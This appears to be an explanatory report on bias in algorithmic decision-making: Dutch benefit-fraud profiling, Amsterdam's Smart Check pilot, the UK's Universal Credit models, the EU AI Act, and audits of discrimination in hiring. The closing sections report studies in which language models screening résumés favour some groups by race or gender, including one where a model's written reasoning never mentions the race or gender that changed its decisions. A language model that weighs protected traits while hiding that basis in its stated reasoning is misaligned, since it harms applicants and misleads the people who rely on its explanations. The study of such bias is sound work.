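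None of these criteria refers to origin. The distance rule has an obvious rationale, since a student who claims to rent a room two streets from their parents may still live at home. But students from migrant families were more likely to fit the profile. In 2023 journalists questioned lawyers for several hundred accused students and found that almost all the students had a migration background. DUO stopped using the profile, and in March 2024 the consultancy PwC concluded that the checks had discriminated indirectly. The government apologised and later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

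Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule or practice discriminates indirectly if it puts people of a certain ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the institution can objectively justify it by showing that it is a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. As in US disparate-impact cases, intent is not required.

A Bulgarian case decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2015 shows how the test works. An electricity company had placed meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it because of the residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination if the company had a less harmful way to protect its network.

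Preventing grant fraud is also a legitimate aim, so the case against DUO's profile depended on whether the profile was suitable and necessary for that aim. The childcare model's nationality indicator raised a different legal problem, because the directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. The data protection authority relied instead on the requirement to process personal data fairly, and found no reasonable relationship between the distinction by nationality and its purpose.

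The age of a citizen service number is harder to classify. It seems neutral, but Toeslagen used it to measure how long someone had lived in the country, so it was predictable that recent migrants would be disadvantaged. To defend such an indicator, an agency would need evidence that it identifies incorrect claims and that no less harmful indicator would work as well. Past checks cannot easily provide this evidence because they mostly cover people the agency already suspected. The same problem complicates any later attempt to build a fair model, including Amsterdam's for welfare fraud.

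## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019, as the childcare benefits scandal was becoming public, Amsterdam began designing its own model to find incorrect welfare applications. Officials wanted to avoid repeating the scandal, so they left nationality and gender out of the model, tested it for bias and consulted outside experts and welfare clients. In November 2023 the city stopped using it because officials could not be sure it did not discriminate.

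Most of the public evidence about the model, Smart Check, comes from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports explains the statistics in a separate methods article. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead wrote tests, which officials ran on the real data, sharing only the totals.

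### What Smart Check was meant to replace

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, which may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since an error found before payment does not become a debt.

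The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that makes its reasoning easy to inspect. In simplified form, it calculates:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each x is one of 15 features, and each f is a curve the model learns for that feature. Staff can therefore see how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the score. The features included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

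The model converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged applications above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

Smart Check learned from records of 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that such records can pass on old biases. The city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. The records also had the selective labels problem, because they covered only people whom staff had already decided to investigate. More than half of the records carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

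### Advice for and against

The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project. But after three meetings, the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare clients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to year of birth as a risk factor. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

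Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that no technical change could make the model acceptable. He warned that correcting it for one characteristic might leave it biased against people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The first model and its correction

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. This "false positive share" differs from the false positive rate at issue in the COMPAS dispute. Lighthouse Reports calculated both measures, and two others, for the original model.

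| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. As with COMPAS, the conflict comes from a difference in base rates. The percentages imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants had the label "investigation-worthy".

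The city's measure also allows a gap that honest applicants might object to. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of each group, the false positive rate would still have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group needed no investigation.

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Specialists re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged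 women and Dutch nationals more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. In the standard version of this technique, the weight of a case is the number of such cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose the records cover 50 Western and 50 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 20 and 30 of them. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 25 applicants with problems. A Western applicant with a problem therefore counts as 25/20, or 1.25 people, and a non-Western one as 25/30, or about 0.83. For applicants without a problem, the weights are about 0.83 and 1.25. After weighting, problems are equally common in both groups, so treating a feature as suspicious merely because non-Western applicants often have it improves the model's fit to the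 data less.

Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions, and the correction seemed to work. On the older applications, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong, shown in the last row of the table, grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports also found that the correction had widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked for.

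### The live pilot

From spring to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The model also flagged more applications for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. It was no better than they were at finding the applications that needed investigation. By contrast, openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives. The comparison may be unreliable whichever account is right. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would leave only their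 earlier results, on different applicants, for comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center article, however, caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the evaluation's bias analysis was inconclusive, which is plausible for a pilot of this size. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six if the model treated both groups alike.

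Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, shortly after de Zwart formally advised the city to do so. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

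### Why the correction did not last

Reweighting changes a model by an amount that depends on the old data. Suppose the original model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of non-Western applicants and 10 per cent of Western ones, and reweighting halved the first figure, making the groups equal. If the original model would have wrongly flagged only 12 per cent of a new set of non-Western applicants, the same correction would reduce that to 6 per cent, and Western applicants, still at 10 per cent, would be worse off. A change in who applies, or in the mistakes they make, could therefore reverse the bias even if the model stayed the same.

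The test on old data was also fairly lenient. The city seems to have tested the correction on the same applications that had revealed the problem, and a correction chosen because it works on one set of cases will often work less well on the next. Staff may also have judged cases differently over time, since they used a subjective label to decide whether a flag was "wrong".

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations mainly to a low threshold. More than half the cases in the model's training data warranted investigation, so the model overestimated the share among ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold could have fixed this, but it might not have removed the new bias. The available figures don't show whether that bias came from a change in the applicants, chance or inconsistent labels. To find out, the city would have needed to investigate a random sample of applications regardless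 of score, as the IRS does in its research audits.

### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect and correct. A caseworker may not know why an application looked suspicious, or may not admit the reason, and nobody can rerun the decision with a different name on the form. An algorithm's developers have to choose the outcome it predicts, its inputs and its training data. An auditor can examine each choice and run the program again on altered cases. The argument holds only if the institution keeps the program, the data and a record of these choices, and lets auditors see them.

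Amsterdam's experience strongly supports the claim about detection. The city measured the model's bias before it affected anyone, and in doing so also learned about its caseworkers' bias. Ordinary complaints would probably not have revealed this, because a woman under investigation cannot know whether the caseworker would have approved the same application from a man. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, reports that the welfare department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023. Since 2020, the department had registered only four complaints whose description mentioned discrimination.

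When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept because the old process was also biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. The 2024 letter also announced a trial that would add random checks to the checks prompted by suspicion, to test whether bias affects enforcement.

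But detecting bias depends on an institution's willingness to look for it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Even Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its analysis for the reporters, because it could no longer recreate the original split between training and test data.

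The evidence on correction is weaker. The developers could retrain Smart Check far more easily than anyone could retrain a department of caseworkers, but they could not know whether the improvement would last. When it failed, they could notice within months and switch the model off.

### The choice to look for fraud among the poor

A different objection would apply even if the correction had held. Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that computer scientists often define problems too narrowly. They may treat fairness as a relation between a model's inputs and outputs, and leave out the institution that acts on the outputs. The paper calls this the "framing trap". It also describes a "solutionism trap", the failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology.

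To test Smart Check for bias, Amsterdam compared women with men and Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, but everyone in the comparison had applied for welfare. Even if needless investigations had been divided evenly among these groups, they would all have fallen on people with little money. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it. Such a system could use similar records and methods, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

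In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2022) argues that the conflict between fairness measures looks inescapable only because researchers study a single decision in isolation. For "substantive" fairness, they must also ask why the groups differ before the decision and why an unfavourable decision does so much harm. Reforms that reduce either the differences or the harm can make the choice between measures less important. If an investigation did applicants no harm, for example, it would matter much less whether the city equalised false positive rates or false positive shares.

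Amsterdam had some room for such reforms, although Dutch social security law counts any failure to report required information as fraud. The 2024 letter announced that the city would distinguish more sharply between mistakes and deliberate abuse, reduce fines and shorten the repayment period for debts that people had run up unintentionally. None of these changes requires a model. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, similarly argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that the only way to prevent discrimination is to address its deeper causes. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and treats risk profiling as a threat to the presumption of innocence, privacy and the right to social security.

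The best reply to this objection is that a city paying out public money has to check some claims, and that a missed error can leave a family with a debt. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited the home of every applicant, which treated them equally in one sense but was intrusive. The city continued to investigate welfare applicants after it stopped Smart Check, so the objection applies just as much to the caseworkers. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, takes a middle position and would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics.

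The Amsterdam case is therefore consistent with both claims, because they concern different questions. Measurement can show whether women bear more of the burden than men, but not how heavy that burden should be or whether welfare applicants should be the ones to bear it.

### Universal Credit in Britain

Unlike Amsterdam, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept using its model. Since 2022 it has used machine learning to assess requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can request an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment, puts the number of advances in 2024–25 at 1.4 million and their value at £0.8 billion. The model refers risky requests to staff, who decide whether to pay.

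An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. It became public only after a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the DWP promised to publish such analyses after criticism from a parliamentary committee. An analysis it published in July 2025 found that the model disproportionately referred older claimants and non-UK nationals, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*.

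The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, then asked whether the model used nationality. IMA (2026) reports that it was assured, based on classified information from the department, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor. This assurance does not explain the disparity, and outsiders cannot look for proxies for nationality without seeing the model's inputs. Amsterdam, by contrast, disclosed its model's features and code.

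The known benefits are modest. The department's top official told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

In November 2026 the department was running a limited live test of another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions. These "Targeted Case Reviews" look for underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* found that 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, below the expected 24 per cent. Four out of five people reviewed therefore had correct claims, and better selection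 could spare some of them a review.

It may be hard to find out who benefits. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the results were for each protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply, which said that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures by group. A review is not formally a fraud investigation, but a request for documents can still have serious consequences, as it did for the Dutch parents.

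### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A tool like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk even though staff make the final decision, because the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile individuals.

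Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. Public bodies that use these systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register their use and tell people when a system is involved in decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation.

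These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 under the 2024 text, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Under the 2024 text, public authorities had until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

Amsterdam had voluntarily done much of this by 2023, including impact assessments, bias tests, public registration and staff training, but its correction still failed. The Act's requirement to monitor systems in use would help an agency notice such a failure. But the Act does not specify which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable, so each agency will have to make these choices, as Amsterdam did, and defend them.

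## Hiring experiments that separate direct from inherited discrimination

An auditor can test an algorithm by running it twice on the same file, changing only the applicant's name. Economists have long used a similar test on human employers, called a correspondence audit. Researchers send fictitious job applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually a name, and compare the responses. If the gap in responses is too large to be chance, the name must have caused it, so the gap measures direct discrimination.

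In the best-known audit, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with distinctively White names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), by Kline, Rose and Walters, reports a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Both studies measured direct discrimination, despite the second one's title.

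A correspondence audit gives every applicant the same résumé, but real applicants rarely have identical ones. If teachers, referees or earlier employers treated one group worse, its members will have fewer qualifications to list, and the audit removes that difference. An employer could therefore pass the audit and still reject people because of how others had treated them.

### Total, direct and systemic discrimination

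Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, propose a way to measure what the audit leaves out. They treat hiring as one decision in a network, where earlier decisions can change what later decision-makers see. A researcher first chooses a "reference qualification", the standard by which two applicants count as equally qualified. Three quantities follow:

- Total discrimination is the gap in average outcomes between equally qualified members of two groups.
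- Direct discrimination is the gap between members of the two groups who have identical files.
- Systemic discrimination is the rest of the total gap, which arises because equally qualified people have different files.

In symbols, let H(g, s) be the chance that an employer hires someone from group g with file s, and let μ(g, q) be the average hiring rate of people in group g with reference qualification q. Then:

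direct discrimination for file s = H(1, s) − H(2, s)

total discrimination at q = μ(1, q) − μ(2, q)

systemic discrimination at q = total discrimination − average direct discrimination

Suppose that applicants from two groups leave school equally qualified, but 30 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 2 get a first job. A second employer, who cannot see which group anyone belongs to, hires 50 per cent of applicants with experience and 20 per cent of those without. The hiring rates are:

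group 1: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%

group 2: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%

Total discrimination is 3 percentage points. The second employer treats identical files identically, so direct discrimination is zero and all 3 points are systemic. They equal the 10-point gap in experience multiplied by the 30-point advantage that experience brings. If the second employer gave no weight to experience, total discrimination would be zero.

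The split is less clear-cut when the second employer discriminates too. Suppose it hires only 46 per cent of group 2's experienced applicants and 10 per cent of the inexperienced ones. Group 2's hiring rate falls to 17.2 per cent, and total discrimination rises to 11.8 percentage points. Direct discrimination is 4 points for experienced applicants and 10 for inexperienced ones, so its average depends on the proportion of each. With group 1's proportions, direct discrimination averages 8.2 points, and the remaining 3.6 points are systemic. With group 2's proportions, the figures are 8.8 and 3.0. Bohren and colleagues also use the midpoint, which here gives 8.5 and 3.3.

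### Unequal signals, unequal skills

Systemic discrimination can arise because equally capable people look different on paper. In the example, this would happen if the first job taught nothing useful but the second employer took it as a sign of ability. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes a recruiter who offers women lower starting pay. A manager who later uses salary history to decide promotions will disadvantage those women, even if the promotion rule ignores gender.

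An employer who knows that a signal understates one group's ability can adjust for it. This correction doesn't work when the employer simply has less information about one group, as lenders do about people with thin credit files. In a 2024 draft, Bohren, Hull and Imas describe an online experiment on this problem. Recruiters saw how men and women had performed on a task and hired women much less often. A second group of 501 participants, acting as hiring managers, then saw scores only for people a recruiter had hired. Among high scorers, the managers hired men 24 percentage points more often than women, and 9 of those points were systemic. Low-scoring women may have gained slightly from the missing information.

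The other source is an unequal chance to build skill. If the first job does teach something useful, a larger share of group 2 will be less productive when they apply for the second job. People may also invest less because they expect discrimination. In a laboratory experiment in Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), an earlier version of the paper, one company openly paid members of one group less for the same effort. Those participants worked less, so they also earned less from a second company that treated both groups alike.

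When skills differ, the result depends heavily on the reference qualification. Suppose the second employer in the example prefers experienced applicants only because the first job made them more productive. A researcher will then find 3 points of systemic discrimination when comparing people who had equal ability at the end of school, but none when comparing people who are equally productive when they apply for the second job.

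Bohren and colleagues use an invented case about cancer screening to show how far such choices can change a conclusion. Nurses record patients' medical histories, doctors use the notes to recommend screening, and three economists test for racial discrimination. The first gives doctors identical notes for Black and White patients and finds a slight advantage for Black patients. The second has patients tell the nurses identical histories and finds a slight advantage for White patients, because the nurses describe their histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a large advantage for White patients, because Black patients are less likely to know which of their relatives had cancer. All three measure correctly, but each counts a different set of earlier disadvantages.

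The choice of which workers to compare can also decide a legal case. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company's requirement of a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. The rule treated Black and White workers with diplomas alike, but discrimination in schooling had left fewer Black workers with one, and the diploma had no bearing on whether they could do the work. The Court compared workers by their ability to do the job and found discrimination, which it would not have found if it had compared workers with the same education.

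Bohren and colleagues ask researchers to state their choice. They accept that a setting may have several reasonable ones, so their measure cannot determine how much past disadvantage an employer should be held responsible for. It can show how much of a gap depends on the answer to that question.

### Two rounds of applications to car-parts shops

The article's two field experiments use what Bohren and colleagues call an iterated audit. A standard audit measures direct discrimination at one stage, while an iterated audit also measures how a decision at an earlier stage affects later treatment of the same kind of applicant.

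In the first experiment, the researchers sent résumés to entry-level sales vacancies at five US car-parts and car-dealership chains. They chose this sector because Kline, Rose and Walters had found an especially large racial gap in it, so the results are weak evidence about employers in general. Each vacancy received four applications, from people with distinctively Black or White names, with or without one earlier job at a similar firm. All the applicants had finished high school and taken a car-repair course while enrolled.

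The analysis covers 1,001 observations. Among applicants without experience, 25.6 per cent of those with White names received a callback, compared with 13.2 per cent of those with Black names. Among applicants with experience, the rates were 31 and 27 per cent. Employers therefore seemed to discriminate most against Black applicants looking for a first job, who needed that job to face less discrimination later. However, the estimate of how much experience narrows the gap is imprecise, at 8.3 percentage points with a standard error of 4.4.

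To estimate systemic discrimination in the second round, the researchers had to work out how many people of each race would have got a first job. They surveyed 107 hiring managers in the industry, who estimated that 55 per cent of callbacks to inexperienced applicants led to an offer, with little difference by race. They also counted local openings and found a median of eight per municipality.

The number of openings matters because a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. As a rough illustration, suppose that each application succeeds or fails independently, at the callback rates above and the 55 per cent conversion rate. With one opening, about 14 per cent of White applicants and 7 per cent of Black applicants get a first job. With eight openings, the figures are 70 and 45 per cent, and with 40 they are 99.8 and 95 per cent. The gap in experience is widest when the number of openings is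 moderate, which is why the researchers suggest concentrating help for first-time applicants in such places.

At the median number of openings, total discrimination in the second round was nearly twice direct discrimination, so a standard audit of experienced applicants would have missed almost half of the total. This share comes partly from a model because the study did not follow real workers from one job to the next. The calculation also depends on managers' recollections of how often a callback becomes an offer.

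### The same woman with two recommendation letters

In the first experiment, candidates either had experience or didn't. Recommendation letters can vary in far too many ways for researchers to test each one, so the second experiment used a different version of the iterated audit. The researchers produced letters like those that men and women tend to receive and showed them to employers.

The researchers gave ChatGPT identical résumés with male or female names and asked it to write the letters. One letter described a man as a "self-driven, highly capable professional", while another described a woman as diligent, with strong communication skills. They then assembled three sets of applications. Set A had male names and letters written for men. Set B had the same letters, changed to use female names and pronouns. Set C had female names and letters written for women.

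The participants were 296 hiring managers who recruited for science and engineering jobs. Each rated four candidates on how likely the manager was to advance them and what hourly wage the manager would expect to pay. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used the ratings to match them with real applicants. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations. A positive number means the first set did better, and the middle row is the difference between the other two.

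| Sets compared | What differs | Hiring likelihood | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C (total) | Name and letter | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| A and B (direct) | Name only | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| B and C (systemic) | Letter only | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The name alone had no statistically significant effect on either outcome. The letters accounted for essentially all of the disadvantage, even though the managers could see that the résumés were equally strong. Recent correspondence audits give men and women the same documents, which may help explain why they find little discrimination against women on average.

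The experiment shows that differences in letters can matter, but it gives a less reliable estimate of how much they matter in practice. The researchers used only two male and two female candidates. They checked that ChatGPT's sample letters contained the gender differences known from earlier studies, then asked for 25 letters per candidate in a similar style. Human referees might write letters that differ less, or in other ways. The differences are also hard to measure. Standard word counts for traits such as leadership and ability explained almost none of the gap in ratings, so an employer who checked letters for those words would probably have missed the problem.

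Telling managers about past discrimination may not be enough to correct for it. Imas (2023), in *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit*, registered an earlier experiment with 208 hiring managers and three similar sets of résumés. Set C contained Black applicants with less work experience, in line with a 2003 audit that had found discrimination in entry-level hiring. According to the 2022 working paper, the managers knew about that audit and how discrimination had produced the difference in experience. They still rated set C about a fifth of a standard deviation below the White applicants in set A. Black applicants with the same work experience as set A were rated about as highly as set A.

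### Name tests of language models

Researchers can run correspondence audits on language models far more cheaply than on employers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used real applications for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and gender. Later results conflict, partly because the studies differ in their models, prompts and outcome measures.

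In the broadest recent test, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name, and 13 of the models also judged twice as many pairs that differed by gender. The table shows the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured White or male names.

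| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White and male names. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black and female names, by as much as 3.01 points for race (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5.80 for gender (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused the reversal by adjusting the models' behaviour after the initial training. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a single model is weak evidence about other models of its generation.

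In most pairs in these tests, both names received the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two names different answers in only 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. A small average gap can still affect many people if a model screens millions of applications.

A model can also appear unbiased in a simple test but show bias in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés and told them to avoid bias. With a short prompt, the gaps by race and gender were close to zero. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and published culture statement, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt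 also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Across all conditions, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

The praise for diversity in Meta's statement might have explained the result, but the gaps remained about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

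Results for other outcomes can favour men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, estimates for the male versions were 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher on average. Differences by race were less consistent.

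These results do not necessarily contradict the interview tests, since a model could recommend women for interview more often and still suggest lower pay for them. Keita and colleagues also changed the wording along with the name, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. A male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Male-coded wording raised it in all eight combinations of model and role.

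Keita and colleagues cite further conflicting studies. In a 2025 study, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher marks but Black men lower ones. In a 2024 study, three models that match résumés to jobs by similarity favoured female names in only 11.1 per cent of tests. An employer can't safely assume that the results for one model or task apply to another.

### Why a null result on names is not enough

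If a language model replaces the second employer in the worked example and ignores names, a name-swap test will correctly show a gap of zero, however many résumés the auditor submits. The model will still select 29 per cent of group 1 and 26 per cent of group 2, because it favours experience that group 2 had less chance to get.

A model that favours group 2 could also hide the problem. If it raised every group 2 applicant's chance by 3 points, the selection rates would be equal, because direct discrimination in favour of group 2 would offset systemic discrimination against it. Gao and colleagues reject a preference in either direction as unequal treatment. Someone concerned with total discrimination might welcome the offset, but it is a crude remedy because it helps people who got a first job as much as people who lost one to discrimination. There is also little reason to expect the preference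 to match the size of the past disadvantage, since a company description can trigger the preference.

Several tests have varied parts of the applicant's file other than the name. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, which suggests that they inferred race. To reduce this bias, the researchers compared the models' average internal activity for inputs about Black and White people, treated the difference as a "race direction", and moved all later activity to the midpoint along it. In the open models they tested, this usually brought gaps below 1 percentage point. This change stops a model from using race, but the model could still prefer applicants with more experience.

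Writing style can also affect a model's recommendations. In a 2024 experiment that Keita and colleagues cite, models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. None of these experiments examined career gaps, which would be an obvious feature to test because women more often interrupt paid work to care for children.

The salary study is most similar to the recommendation-letter experiment because its gendered descriptions had an effect of their own. But a language model generated the phrases, and the researchers did not check how often real men and women use them. The study therefore shows that such wording can lower a salary estimate, but it does not measure how much the wording lowers estimates for actual applicants.

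For that, an auditor needs résumés whose contents differ between groups as they do in the population. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,884 of them for five occupations, using US statistics on education, experience, names and places of residence. They divide the total effect of gender or race on a model's score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

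Qualifications here mean education and years of experience, and proxies mean name and state of residence. The researchers ran 120 tests on different combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and trait. In 53, both qualifications and proxies had significant effects. In six, the direct and indirect effects cancelled each other out, so an auditor who compared only average scores would have found nothing wrong.

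Yu and colleagues still found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests where the résumé did not state or show the trait. This result needs careful interpretation, because a model can respond only to what is in the file. The researchers grouped names into broad categories for their calculations, so some of the "direct" effect may come from details of the names that the categories left out.

Yu and colleagues treat the effect that passes through qualifications as potentially lawful, because US employers can defend a disparity that results from job-related criteria. Bohren and colleagues would count part of the same effect as systemic discrimination if earlier discrimination caused the difference in qualifications. Researchers can use PopResume to measure how much of a gap passes through experience, but not to determine why one group has less experience.

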